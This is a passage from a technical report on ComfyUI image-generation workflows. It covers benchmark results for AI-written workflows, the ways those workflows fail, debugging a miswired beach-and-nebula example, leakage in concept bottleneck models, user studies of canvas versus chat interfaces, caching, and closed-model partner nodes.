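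In their own system, Li and colleagues tried to recover the reasoning behind 882 published workflows. Language models reduced each workflow to a skeleton of nodes and connections, inferred the strategy behind it, and then guessed the request it might have been built for. The team then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to go from request to strategy to skeleton, and GPT-5 revised the drafts.

People ran the resulting workflows and inspected the outputs, so this study depends less on an AI judge. On the team's own 30 test tasks, the category percentages imply that 26 workflows ran and 18 fulfilled the request. A larger model that the team trained to go straight from request to workflow produced only 17 that ran and 10 that succeeded, so the intermediate strategy seems to have helped. The results were weaker on 20 complex and creative tasks from ComfyBench, where ten workflows ran and five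 succeeded. GPT-5 also succeeded on five when it retrieved similar examples, and ComfyAgent succeeded on four.

### The newest scores

These are the published ComfyBench results, in per cent:

| System | Tasks | Pass rate | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComfyAgent, 2024 | 200 | 56.0 | 32.5 |
| ComfyMind, May 2025 | 200 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| ComfyUI-R1, 2025 | 200 | 67 | not reported |
| ComfySearch, January 2026 | 200 | 92.5 | 71.5 |
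| SymbOmni, 2026 | 200 | 100.0 | 86.0 |
| Li and colleagues, July 2026 | 20 harder tasks | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| OmniHarness, September 2026 | 200 | 100.0 | 92.5 |

OmniHarness first practices on 50 rounds of tasks that it generates itself. It saves successful workflows as templates and records how often each one works. It tries validated templates first, meaning those used at least three times with a success rate of 50% or more. Xu and colleagues let it keep learning during the benchmark, so later tasks could benefit from earlier ones. OmniHarness resolved 95.0% of creative tasks but only 83.3% of complex ones, which suggests that the original labels are no longer a good measure of difficulty for the best systems.

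Small differences in the table mean little, because results for nominally the same system vary widely. *ComfySearch* (2026) reports a resolve rate of 64.0% for ComfyMind, while ComfyMind's own team reported 83.0%, a difference of 38 tasks. The OmniHarness comparison, which uses DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, reports 78.5%. Differences in the language model and in the image models available to each team may explain part of the spread.

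A better language model does not necessarily help, either. ComfyAgent resolved 19 of the 100 complex and creative tasks with GPT-4o. In the study by Li and colleagues, it resolved four of 20 tasks with GPT-5. The second sample is small and the judges were different, but there is no sign of a large improvement. Most of the progress since 2024 seems to have come from templates, feedback and retries.

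### How generated workflows fail

Some faults prevent a workflow from running. In *Chat2Workflow*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found unclosed brackets and stray formatting marks that made the file unreadable, and connections to nonexistent nodes. On ComfyBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini did badly because they changed nodes or parameters without checking that the new ones were valid. The model described by Li and colleagues tended to replace rare nodes with common ones, which could break the connections around them.

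ComfyUI validates a workflow before executing it, so the user should get an error about a missing required connection or an output of the wrong type before any picture appears. A missing extension or model file normally causes an error too, because ComfyUI lacks the code for a node or a loader has nothing to load. Two models with incompatible architectures can be harder to spot, because each may load correctly and the problem appears only when they are used together.

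Other workflows run but produce the wrong result. Of ComfyAgent's 200 workflows, 112 ran but only 65 resolved their tasks, so 47 ran without producing what was requested. In an example from Xu and colleagues' comparison with ComfyUI-R1, the task was to combine two images, but ComfyAgent's workflow loaded the second one and never used it. In another case, the request was for an anime-style portrait of a nurse, and the portrait came out in a different style.

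No error message identifies the cause in these cases, so the user has to notice that something is wrong with the picture and trace it back through the workflow. An unused image is fairly easy to find on the canvas because nothing leads out of its node, but a wrong style could come from the checkpoint, the prompt or several other settings.

### Compared with end-to-end image models

ComfyBench provides little evidence on how generated workflows compare with current end-to-end models, because nearly all the systems in its published tables write workflows. The most direct comparison is between ComfyMind and GPT-Image-1. ComfyMind scored slightly higher on GenEval because it did better on five of the benchmark's six skills. On Reason-Edit, a test of complicated editing instructions, it scored 0.906, which Guo and colleagues describe as matching proprietary models.

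Guo and colleagues attribute part of the GenEval result to rewriting the prompt and checking the output before accepting it. A program could do the same with GPT-Image-1 by generating a picture, having another model check it, and trying again. The comparison therefore does not isolate the benefit of a workflow, but it does show that users can have one without giving up picture quality, at least compared with the best end-to-end model of early 2025.

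### Changing a workflow that already exists

Editing starts with a working workflow, so a test of modifying workflows is more relevant here than a test of writing them. ComfyBench's vanilla tasks are fairly close to such a test, because each needs only small changes to a tutorial. ComfyAgent resolved 46% of them, but only 26% when Xue and colleagues removed the component that adapts details. OmniHarness resolved 97%. The newest systems can evidently handle small variations on a familiar workflow, although the benchmark doesn't require them to start from the tutorial.

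Zhong and colleagues tested successive changes more directly. Their benchmark has 27 tasks for Dify and Coze, two platforms on which businesses connect language models, documents and other tools. Each task has two to four rounds. The language model writes a workflow in the first round and has to add, change or remove something in each later one. In one task, the model first writes a workflow that turns a person's learning goals into a study plan, then has to extend it to produce a full set of tutorials. The team ran every workflow on three test cases, which also covered the requirements from earlier rounds.

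| Language model | Pass rate, per cent | Resolve rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.2 | 60.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.3 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.5 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 34.5 |

Most of the 15 models did worse as the rounds went on, though the decline slowed after the first change. In the study-plan task, Kimi K2 added a connection the platform does not allow in response to the second request, so the workflow could no longer run. Automatic repairs and up to five attempts raised GPT-5.2's resolve rate by about six points. These models are all about a year old or more, and current ones would probably score higher.

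The decline only partly reflects how hard editing is. A later workflow has to satisfy more requirements, so it would be harder to write even from scratch. Unlike a person changing one setting on the canvas, the models regenerated the whole workflow in every round, so they could damage parts the user had not mentioned.

*COMFYCLAW* (2026) describes a language model that builds and revises a ComfyUI workflow through a series of individual edits to its nodes and connections. This should reduce unintended changes to the rest of the workflow. Testing this would mean giving a model a working workflow, asking for one change, and counting how many other nodes it altered. Nobody appears to have published such a test for ComfyUI. ComfyUI now has its own Comfy Agent, which can build, edit and run workflows from a chat window, but the company does not seem to have released success rates for it.

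## Reading a workflow to see what it does

Before changing a workflow that another person or a language model wrote, a user has to work out what it does. The user can learn many things from the dependency graph without running the workflow, such as which settings apply and which inputs reach the sampler. The graph shows much less about what happens inside each neural network, and some people find the graph itself hard to read.

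### What a reader can find out

The connections determine the order of operations. In the beach workflow, the decoder has to wait for the sampler, which has to wait for the photographs and prompts. The two photographs do not depend on each other, so ComfyUI can encode either one first. The listing also includes settings that few users would think to ask about, such as the sampling method (uni_pc_bh2) and a 15-digit seed.

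*reComposer* (2026) contrasts this with prompt-based tools, where a prompt becomes harder to interpret and revise as the user adds constraints. A unified model can describe its own work in words, but the descriptions are sometimes wrong.

The intermediate outputs are only partly informative. Nodes in the beach workflow pass 11 outputs to one another, not counting the networks from the checkpoint file. Three are pictures (the two photographs and the final result), and two are latents (one blank and one finished). The other six encode the photographs and prompts as arrays of numbers that people can't read directly.

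Workflows that pass text, masks or finished pictures between steps give a reader much more to look at. *Protosampling* (2026) describes newer tools, including FLORA and Runway's workflows, that turn pieces of media into nodes and show outputs as the workflow produces them. It also notes a drawback of graph-based tools: each run clears and regenerates the outputs. So a user who wants to compare two versions may need to save the first one.

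A listing also lets someone repeat a run, provided the files it names have not changed. "beach.png" and "sd21-unclip-h.ckpt" are only file names, so a different file under either name would change the picture without changing the workflow. An end-to-end model can be just as repeatable if the person running it keeps the weights, request, settings and seed. ComfyUI saves most of this information in its images, but users of a hosted chatbot often cannot see the seed or keep a copy of the weights.

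### Finding a fault in the beach workflow

A reader can find some faults in a workflow, such as the misplaced nebula photograph in the second listing of the beach workflow, from the supplement to *Symbolic Representation for Any-to-Any Generative Tasks*. Three of the 17 connections are wrong.

One way to find the fault is to follow the nebula photograph forwards through the workflow. `loadimage_2` passes it to `clipvisionencode_36`, which passes the encoded version to `unclipconditioning_37`. That node's output, `conditioning_37`, goes to the "negative" input of `ksampler_3`. This connection is wrong because the request was for a nebula sky.

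Working backwards from the sampler shows what each of its inputs contains. The positive input receives the prompt "beautiful photograph" with the beach attached. The negative input receives "bad hands" with the nebula attached. Three inputs differ from the correct version:

| Input | Receives in the faulty listing | Should receive |
|---|---|---|
| `unclipconditioning_37`, conditioning | `conditioning_7` (negative prompt) | `conditioning_19` (prompt and beach) |
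| `ksampler_3`, positive | `conditioning_19` (prompt and beach) | `conditioning_37` (prompt and both photographs) |
| `ksampler_3`, negative | `conditioning_37` (negative prompt and nebula) | `conditioning_7` (negative prompt) |

The likely effect on the picture follows from how the sampler uses its two inputs. At each step, it predicts the noise once with the positive input and once with the negative input. With the guidance setting of 8, it combines the predictions as

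ε = ε_neg + 8(ε_pos − ε_neg) = 8ε_pos − 7ε_neg.

The nebula affects only ε_neg, which has a negative weight, so the sampler should steer away from the nebula. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues show only one finished picture for this task and do not state which listing produced it.

The repair consists of three replacement lines:

```
workflow.connect("conditioning_19", "unclipconditioning_37", "conditioning")
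workflow.connect("conditioning_37", "ksampler_3", "positive")
workflow.connect("conditioning_7", "ksampler_3", "negative")
```

Someone in a hurry might swap the sampler's two inputs and leave the first connection alone. That would move the nebula to the positive input, but it would also move "bad hands" there and the beach to the negative input. The reader has to understand the whole branch to fix it properly.

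The prompts are also wrong for this request, because neither mentions a beach or a nebula. One excludes "bad hands", which is odd for a landscape, so the prompts may be left over from another workflow. Even if the connections were repaired, all the subject matter would have to come from the photographs.

ComfyUI's type check would not catch any of these faults, because all three faulty connections carry an encoded prompt to an input that accepts one, and the prompts are valid text. Chen and colleagues' automatic revision would not help either, because it starts only when there is an error. A person, or another program that knows what the user asked for, has to compare the workflow with the request.

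The names in a listing affect how easy this comparison is. The encoded negative prompt is named `negative_conditioning_7` in the correct dataflow listing but `conditioning_7` in the faulty one, so a reader of the faulty listing has to look up node 7 to learn that it contains "bad hands". The fault would probably be easier to spot on ComfyUI's canvas, because a line would run from the nebula's branch to an input named "negative".

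If SEED-X returned a beach with an ordinary sky, the user would notice the same problem but would have no workflow branch to trace. The model might have ignored the second photograph or given it too little weight, and the user could not look up which.

### What the graph leaves unexplained

Suppose the user repairs the workflow and the new sky contains a green ring that is in neither photograph. The user can see from the graph that the sampler ran for 26 steps with certain inputs and settings, but not why those steps produced a ring, because the cause lies in the network's weights and internal calculations. The user can change the seed or remove a photograph to see whether the ring disappears, but that requires experimenting with the workflow as well as reading it.

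A second limit is that an intermediate output from a neural network may contain information that its name doesn't suggest, and the next network may use that information. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in concept bottleneck models, a type of classifier that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes how they work. One network, g, looks at a picture x and gives a score to each of several concepts that people understand. For a bird, these might include "black wings" and "medium-sized". A second network, f, predicts the species from those scores:

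x → g(x) = ĉ → f(ĉ) = ŷ

A user can read the scores, correct a mistaken one and run f again. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. This is close to what explicit workflows are meant to offer, because the model has an intermediate step that a person can read and change.

In 2021, two groups found that the scores could be misleading. Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of a picture affected each concept score, and found that an accurate score did not necessarily depend only on that concept's features. Mahinpei and colleagues found that when the scores were continuous numbers, the second network could extract information from them about other concepts or the final answer, which researchers call leakage.

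Suppose that crows and ravens both have black wings, and that the first network tends to give "black wings" a score of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. A reader would interpret both scores as "yes", but the second network could use the difference to tell the species apart.

Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage about the answer in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells you about B. It occurs when

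I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

where Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the correct answer. In other words, the representation contains more information about the answer than the concept does. The definition of leakage between concepts is similar, with another concept in place of Y.

### How leakage affects editing

Leakage can make a correct edit harmful. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that a human correction replaces a score with only the information it was meant to carry, which may lower a leaky model's accuracy. In the bird example, changing 0.91 to 1 would improve the concept score but make the final prediction worse, because it would remove the hidden clue that the bird was a crow.

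The same paper measures leakage as how much more accurate the model is than the best possible predictor that knows only the true concepts. Any extra accuracy must come from other information. This test can miss leakage in a model that also makes other mistakes, because those mistakes can cancel out the extra accuracy.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training examples so they carry no information about the pictures or the answers, then retrains the model. If the model still predicts well, it must be passing information through its concept layer in some other way. The paper's own design showed no sign of this leakage in its tests. An existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its second network used information about the answer contained in continuous concept scores.

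Leakage scores can themselves mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports these results for four designs, each trained once, with zero meaning no extra information:

| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

ECBM looks best only because it predicts the answer from the picture rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores contain little extra information, but they do not explain its prediction.

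One remedy, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to round every score to yes or no before passing it to the second network. This would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but it can also remove information that the model needs. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real sets of concepts are usually incomplete, and gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales. If such a model can use only its listed concepts, it may do the task badly.

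Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends some leakage as benign and proposes training the model to perform well even when a person has set all the concepts by hand, so that it can use extra information without ignoring corrections. This reasonably addresses the problem of harmful edits. It is less helpful to a reader who wants the concepts to explain the whole prediction, although Espinosa Zarlenga points out that an incomplete set of concepts could not do that even without leakage.

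These results come from classifiers, so they do not provide a leakage rate for image workflows, but they do suggest being careful with encoded images. The encoded nebula photograph in the beach workflow may contain information about its composition, texture and subject as well as its colours, so a user who adds it for the colours could get some of the rest too. Text and black-and-white masks leave less room for hidden information, because the next node receives only the words or regions that a person can also see.

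Some concept models have a bypass, a route by which information from the picture reaches the final prediction without going through the concepts. An explicit workflow graph would show a bypass between nodes as a connection, but it would not show extra information carried inside an existing connection.

### Chained prompts and debugging

The best evidence that visible steps help people comes from work with text. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) split a task into several prompts to a language model, with each prompt's output feeding into the next. Twenty employees of a large software company each did one task twice, once with a chain and once with a single prompt box called Sandbox, using the same language model both times.

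In one task, participants rewrote blunt feedback on a presentation. The chain listed the problems, suggested improvements for each, and then combined everything into a friendly paragraph. In the other task, participants made English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. They could read and edit the text between steps in both tasks.

They rated the two systems on a seven-point scale:

| Rating | Chain | Sandbox |
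|---|---|---|
| Helped them think through the task | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Gave them control | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Felt collaborative | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Result matched the goal | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Participants also rated the chain as more transparent. Two other people, who did not know which system had produced each result, preferred the chain's result 85% and 80% of the time. The chain took slightly longer on average (14.6 minutes compared with 12.4), but the difference was not statistically significant.

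The logs help explain the ratings. In Sandbox, 51% of participants' interactions with the text were reruns of an unchanged prompt, compared with 36% in the chain. When participants edited the text, 77% of their edits in the chain refined what the model had written, compared with 41% in Sandbox, where they more often deleted the output and started again.

Participants used the intermediate steps to trace errors. In the flashcard task, they removed topics unrelated to travel, such as education, before the next step generated sentences about them. One participant noticed that "accommodation" led to better sentences than "topics related to public transportation", so shortening the second topic to "public transportation" might help.

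However, nine of the 20 participants found the chain more complex and harder to learn, and four had trouble seeing how a particular change would affect the final result. Reading a single step was easier than keeping the whole process in mind. Still, most participants wanted to change the chain itself, and 11 succeeded, which suggests they understood its structure reasonably well.

The study has two important limits as evidence about current image workflows. It used a language model from 2021 that struggled with several instructions at once. Current models can handle both tasks in one prompt, so the difference in quality would probably be smaller today. The intermediate outputs were also ordinary sentences, and a ComfyUI user can't inspect an encoded prompt the same way.

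### Diagrams compared with text

In *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs*, Thomas Green and Marian Petre tested the common assumption that diagrams are easier to read than code. They compared how well people understood conditional instructions, such as "if this is true, do that", in text and in LabVIEW, a language in which programs look like circuit diagrams.

According to Arab's (2017) class slides on the paper, its main claim is that the structure of the graphics is harder to scan than the text. The readers included electronics designers who knew circuit diagrams well, so unfamiliar symbols are unlikely to explain the result.

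The match-mismatch conjecture holds that a notation helps when it highlights the information a task requires. Chattratichart and Kuljis explored it in experiments with first-year students who worked with graphical programs (*Some Evidence for Graphical Readership, Paradigm Preference, and the Match-Mismatch Conjecture*, 2001).

If the conjecture is right, neither form should be better for every task. A canvas highlights the connections between steps, so it should help someone trace the nebula back to the wrong input. Text puts similar settings on neighbouring lines, so it should help someone compare two versions of a workflow. The LabVIEW experiments are only partly relevant because the beach workflow contains no conditionals. Large workflows are probably harder to scan in either form.

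### Canvases compared with chat

Three more recent studies compare a canvas of connected items with a chat window that uses similar models. In all three, each participant used both systems.

For *DeckFlow*, Croisdale, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 16 students to make pictures both on a canvas of linked cards and in a chat window. The students had no clear favourite for recreating a given image, but they preferred the canvas for more open goals, such as making a picture for their dining room. Seven students said that chat helped them focus on a single image, while six complained that they could not control which earlier prompts and pictures affected the next result.

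In *VisCanvas*, Ueno, Danzy and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with charts. Twenty graduate students explored data on a canvas and in a chat window, both of which had the same suggestions and chart editors. Fourteen preferred the canvas for open-ended exploration, but for answering a specific question, ten preferred chat and eight the canvas. Students rated the canvas significantly higher for following several lines of analysis at once, but their ratings of mental effort and frustration did not differ significantly. One student liked being able to see previous work without scrolling through a chat history.

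Other users had more difficulty. In *Do Conversational Interfaces Limit Creativity?*, Sood, Llano and McCormack (2025) gave eight people writing tasks and a ready-made graph of prompts. Participants rated the graph 2.9 out of 5 for ease of use, compared with 4.1 for chat. One person who had never used an AI tool completed the task in chat but could not use the graph.

Without that person's answers, the graph scored higher than chat on satisfaction, collaboration and influence on the final text, though still lower on ease of use. None of these differences was statistically significant. Removing the person also leaves out the kind of user who may struggle with a graph. The computer science students in the other two studies were probably better prepared than most people.

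The three systems also differ from ComfyUI in what their canvases contain. Most items in *VisCanvas* and *DeckFlow* are prompts, charts or pictures, which make sense on their own, whereas a ComfyUI canvas consists mainly of operations such as encoding, sampling and decoding. People may therefore prefer a canvas for open-ended tasks because they can see many results side by side, and that preference may not extend to a graph of technical operations. The graph that Sood and colleagues tested is closer to ComfyUI, because its nodes run prompts and an image model, but eight participants are too few to show whether the preference extends to such graphs.

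Kyaw and Sivalingam (2025), in *Node-Based Editing for Multimodal Generation of Text, Audio, Image, and Video*, use nodes that each represent a scene in a story. They suggest that visible nodes can make the system easier for non-technical users, but they had not yet tested it with users. None of the studies with users asked them to predict what an unfamiliar graph would produce or to find a fault in one, so there is still no direct evidence of how well people read these workflows.

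### Hiding the graph

ComfyUI now has an App Mode that hides the graph. *From Workflow to App*, the company's announcement, says that many users wanted to share workflows with clients or colleagues for whom the learning curve was "too steep". In App Mode, the recipient sees only the inputs and outputs that the workflow's author selected. A workflow with dozens of settings might show only three. The rest stay fixed, and the same workflow runs in the background.

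For the recipient, this is much like using an end-to-end model. An app for the beach workflow might have two spaces for photographs, a text box and a button. If the author had built it from the faulty listing, the recipient could upload several photographs of nebulae and get an ordinary sky each time. Nothing on the screen would show that the second photograph was connected to the negative input.

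## Changing a setting or a step

Once a user has found the right setting, changing it takes a few seconds. ComfyUI then runs only the nodes the change affects. In the beach workflow, that can be anywhere from one to ten nodes. But nearly every edit that changes the picture runs the sampler, which takes up most of the processing time, so the user usually waits almost as long as for a new picture.

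### From click to result

Suppose the user has already generated one picture and now lowers the nebula photograph's strength from 0.5 to 0.3. After they press Run, four things happen:

1. The browser sends the whole workflow to the ComfyUI server, which validates it.
2. The server adds the workflow to a queue.
3. ComfyUI orders the nodes so that each one comes after the nodes that feed it.
4. Before running a node, ComfyUI looks for a matching result in its cache, where it stores outputs from earlier runs. If it finds a match, it reuses the stored output. If not, it runs the node and stores the new output.

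Mintlify hosts documentation that reproduces the code for these steps, and ComfyUI's guide for node developers describes the same mechanism.

ComfyUI finds a match by comparing keys. According to *How ComfyUI Caches Work* (Architecture and Beyond), a node's key covers its own type and inputs and those of every node upstream. Lowering the strength therefore changes the keys of the node with that setting and the three nodes downstream, and ComfyUI reuses the outputs of the other nine.

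A key describes how ComfyUI produced an output, not what the output contains. If the user copies the nebula photograph to a new file name and loads the copy, six nodes run again, even though the picture should stay the same. If the user instead overwrites `space_nebula.png` with a different photograph, the file name in the workflow doesn't change, so a loader that relied only on the name would keep using the old output. The image loader avoids this by including in its key a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents.

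ComfyUI's *Execution Model Inversion Guide* warns developers not to rely on the order in which independent nodes run, because that order can depend on what is in the cache. The order doesn't affect the beach workflow, where nodes pass information only through their connections. A change in order could break an extension whose nodes also communicate another way, such as through a shared file.

### How much runs again

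The table below traces several edits through the correct listing of the beach workflow in *Symbolic Representation for Any-to-Any Generative Tasks*. Its entries apply if the first run's outputs are cached and everything else, including the seed, stays the same.

The times are invented for illustration. They are based on 5 seconds to load the checkpoint, 0.3 seconds for each of the 26 sampling steps, 0.5 seconds to decode the picture, and 0.1 or 0.2 seconds for each encoding, loading or saving step. Attaching the photographs and creating the blank canvas take almost no time.

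| Edit | Nodes that run again | Number | Illustrative seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output file name | save | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sampler's guidance setting | sampler, decoder, save | 3 | 8.4 |
| Nebula strength | nebula conditioning, sampler, decoder, save | 4 | 8.4 |
| Beach strength | both conditioning nodes, sampler, decoder, save | 5 | 8.4 |
| Text prompt | prompt encoder, both conditioning nodes, sampler, decoder, save | 6 | 8.5 |
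| Beach photograph | its loader and encoder, both conditioning nodes, sampler, decoder, save | 7 | 8.7 |
| Checkpoint | all except the photograph loaders and blank canvas | 10 | 14.0 |

Running all 13 nodes would take 14.2 seconds, so the cache saves 5.8 seconds when the user changes the nebula strength. However, 5 of those seconds come from not reloading the checkpoint, a delay that an end-to-end model also avoids if it stays in memory between requests. Without the loading time, a full run takes 9.2 seconds and the strength edit takes 8.4, a saving of only about 9%. The sampler takes 7.8 seconds of the edit.

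The saving would be larger with a bigger text encoder. Microsoft's Lens, an image model that ComfyUI supports, uses a 20-billion-parameter language model to encode the prompt, so reusing an encoded prompt could save noticeable time. Caching also helps more when a workflow has several slow steps and the user edits a late one. If the workflow then upscaled the beach picture, the user could change the upscaler's settings without running the beach sampler again.

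### A small edit can change the whole picture

A user can change a single word in a workflow, but the effect may spread across the whole image. Suppose the user changes "surreal" to "calm" in the prompt. If the seed and everything else stay the same, the user knows that this edit caused any change in the result. But the encoded prompt affects all 26 sampling steps, and each step updates the whole latent. The sky may become calmer, as the user wanted, and the shoreline may also move.

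The cache preserves the output of every step before the edited one, but later outputs can change. This helps when a workflow has more than one generator. If a second model turns the beach picture into a video, the user can reword the video's prompt without changing the picture. A model that generated the video directly from the original request would have no finished picture to hold constant. The advantage applies only to edits to later steps, since editing the beach picture would run both generators again.

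### Fixing the seed

To see what a lower strength does, the user needs to keep the seed the same. If G(w, s) is the picture that the workflow generates with nebula strength w and seed s, the useful comparison is

G(0.5, s) and G(0.3, s).

The listing prevents this comparison by default because the sampler's `control_after_generate` setting is "randomize", which replaces the seed after each run. Even renaming the output file, which should leave the picture unchanged, would run three nodes instead of one, and ComfyUI would save a different beach image under the new name.

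The user can prevent this by setting `control_after_generate` to "fixed" before generating. If they wait until they see a picture they like, the seed box will already contain the next picture's seed. They can still recover the right seed from the workflow that ComfyUI saves inside the image.

A second run with a fixed seed and no edits should reuse all 13 outputs. According to ComfyUI's developer guide, save nodes always run, but the code on Mintlify checks the cache before every node, so the second run would probably not save another file.

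A fixed seed produces the same starting noise only if the canvas stays the same size. Widening the picture from 768 to 1,024 pixels changes the latent from 96 by 96 to 128 by 96, so the sampler starts from different noise and the composition may change completely. Small numerical differences can also remain between runs. ComfyUI has an option to use deterministic calculations where possible, but its *Startup Flags* cautions that this "does not guarantee identical images in all cases".

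A single pair of pictures also shows only what the edit did with one seed. Lowering the strength might remove a bright cloud with that seed and change the colour of the sky with another. To find out what the setting usually does, the user would have to try several seeds at both strengths.

None of this is specific to workflows, since any end-to-end model with a seed setting allows the same comparison.

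### Adding and replacing steps

Workflows have a clearer advantage when the user wants to change the structure. Suppose they like the nebula but want the shoreline to follow a sketch. They can add a ControlNet, an extra network that guides an image model with another image, such as an outline or depth map. This takes three new nodes: one loads the sketch, another loads the ControlNet, and a third attaches both to the prompt before it reaches the sampler.

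The user removes the old connection to the sampler's positive input and adds four new connections, so the workflow now has 16 nodes and 20 connections. Only the three new nodes, the sampler, the decoder and the save node need to run, and ComfyUI can reuse the outputs of the other ten. The sketch gives the user a new kind of control without retraining the image model.

A branch lets the user keep both versions. They can add a second sampler, decoder and save node, connect the new sampler to the existing prompt and photographs, and give it different settings. Only the three new nodes run, and the first picture stays as it was. For more complicated branches, ComfyUI's *Changelog* (2026) lists loops, added in September, and a node that selects one of several inputs by name, added in October. For some nodes, ComfyUI can also check whether an input is needed before running the steps that produce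 it, so an unused branch need not take any time.

Loops make it harder to predict from the canvas how many nodes a change will affect. ComfyUI runs a loop by letting a node expand into more nodes during execution, so one box on the canvas can stand for many operations.

Swapping the model can be the simplest structural edit or one of the hardest. If the new checkpoint has the same components as the old one, the user only has to choose another file name. But the beach workflow needs a checkpoint with a vision encoder, which two of its nodes use to encode the photographs, and most image checkpoints do not include one. Moving to a newer family of models would probably mean replacing most of the graph, including the loader, the vision encoders and the nodes that attach the photographs.

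Type checking catches only some mistakes in these edits. It would stop a latent from reaching an input that needs a picture. But all diffusion models share one data type and all decoders share another, so two parts can have compatible types and still not work together. ComfyUI also validates the workflow before the run, so it can check values the user has typed but not those that other nodes will compute.

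Extension developers can weaken these checks further. In one example in the developer guide, a node specifies a range of whole numbers from 0 to 10, but its own validation function approves any value. The browser still enforces the range but the server does not, so a language model that submitted a workflow directly to the server could enter 50, which a person using the canvas could not.

### When an update breaks a workflow

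A workflow also depends on the program that runs it and on the extensions that provide its nodes. When ComfyUI changed how it orders nodes, its developers warned that extensions modifying the old execution code were likely to stop working. The new version also validated some nodes that the old one had skipped, so previously unnoticed faults could now prevent a run.

ComfyUI's developers try to limit this damage. In February 2026, they added a way to replace outdated nodes in existing workflows, and in May they reverted some changes to keep old workflows compatible. They still had to fix "some workflows not working properly" in an update on November 12, 2026.

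Someone who needs to edit a ComfyUI workflow months later should keep the versions of ComfyUI and its extensions that it used, along with the workflow and model files. End-to-end models also depend on software versions, but they usually have fewer separate parts to keep compatible.

### Undoing an edit

People often try a value and then go back, so it helps if ComfyUI still has the old results, which depends on the cache mode.

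ComfyUI's classic mode discards any result that the current workflow does not use. When the user runs the beach workflow at a strength of 0.5 and then at 0.3, ComfyUI discards the first run's results for the four affected nodes. If the user returns to 0.5, ComfyUI has to run those four nodes again, including all 26 sampling steps.

Another mode, called LRU (least recently used), keeps up to a chosen number of results from earlier runs. With a limit of 100, the cache has room for the original 13 results and the four new results from each of 21 other strengths. Undoing any of those edits should be almost immediate. The user can also turn the cache off, so that every run executes all 13 nodes.

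ComfyUI's default caching mode has changed recently. In April 2026, Mintlify's copy of the ComfyUI documentation listed classic caching as the default. By June, ComfyUI's own documentation listed a mode that discards results when the computer is short of memory. Architecture and Beyond reports that an earlier version of that mode kept old results until memory ran low. Keeping those results would make most undos fast.

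It is less clear whether the current default does the same. It has a separate threshold for inactive results, which ComfyUI sets to 100% of the system's memory, up to 96 GB. In the earlier version, the threshold was the amount of memory ComfyUI tried to keep free. If it still is, free memory on most computers will always be below the threshold, and ComfyUI may discard inactive results almost at once. The user can check by undoing an edit and seeing whether the sampler runs.

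In any of these modes, the user has to restore both the seed and the strength. If "randomize" has changed the seed, setting the strength back to 0.5 will produce a third picture rather than the first one.

### When the cache misses an edit

A faulty cache key can be worse than a slow undo, because the user changes an input and gets the old result. They may then conclude that the setting has no effect.

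RunComfy's *H3 Cache Fingerprint (internal)* describes a caching problem with nodes that accept a variable number of reference images. ComfyUI stores the connections to those images in a nested list, but the code that builds the cache key does not follow them. If the user replaces a reference image, the key can stay the same, so the nodes downstream receive an outdated result. The H3CacheBust node forces the update.

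Extension authors can cause the same problem by accident. ComfyUI lets a node provide its own value for detecting changes and compares it with the value from the previous run. If a node returns "true" on every run to signal a change, ComfyUI treats it as unchanged because the value is the same as before. The developer guide recommends returning NaN, a numerical value that does not equal itself.

ComfyUI suggests restarting with the cache turned off to rule out these problems. If the edit then changes the picture, the cache probably caused the problem.

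### Closed models as nodes

ComfyUI's partner nodes make it easy to add a closed commercial model to a workflow, but users can change only the settings that the model's company publishes.

With Google's Nano Banana 2.1, the beach workflow could shrink to four nodes: two to load the photographs, one to call the model and one to save the picture. The partner node accepts up to 14 reference images and has three thinking levels, but ComfyUI's description lists no separate strength setting for each image. If the user wants less nebula, they have to change the prompt, as they would in a chatbot. The dependency graph is explicit, but one node determines how the photographs are combined.

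A closed model can also include steps that the user cannot inspect. Krea 3's "ultra thinking" mode generates several candidates, but the partner node returns only the one the model selects as best. In a workflow made of separate nodes, the user could see all the candidates and change how one is selected.

The cache also works with partner nodes. If the user changes a later step, ComfyUI can reuse the company's previous result, so the user doesn't have to wait or pay for another. But changing the prompt requires a new request, and the company's server may return a different picture even with the same seed.

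Companies can also withdraw a model or a setting. ComfyUI added a node for OpenAI's Sora 2 in October 2025 and removed its Sora nodes in September 2026, after OpenAI retired the models. On September 21, 2026, ComfyUI added a transparent background option for GPT Image 2, then removed it two weeks later. A saved workflow that depended on either would no longer work as designed. Because the workflow's steps are explicit, the user can still replace the missing node and keep the others. Users who run a model on their own computer could avoid the problem by keeping the model file and a compatible version of ComfyUI.

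### The settings that end-to-end models offer

End-to-end models have more settings than they did when Chen and colleagues made their comparison. These examples come from the models that ComfyUI supports:

| What the user wants to change | Beach workflow | End-to-end image models |
|---|---|---|
| Subject or style | prompt, photographs, checkpoint | prompt, reference images |
| Random variation | seed | seed or temperature in some models |
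| Influence of a photograph | strength for each photograph | usually wording; MOSS-Image has a strength for its source image |
| Position of an object | extra nodes, such as a ControlNet | bounding boxes in FLUX 3 Image |
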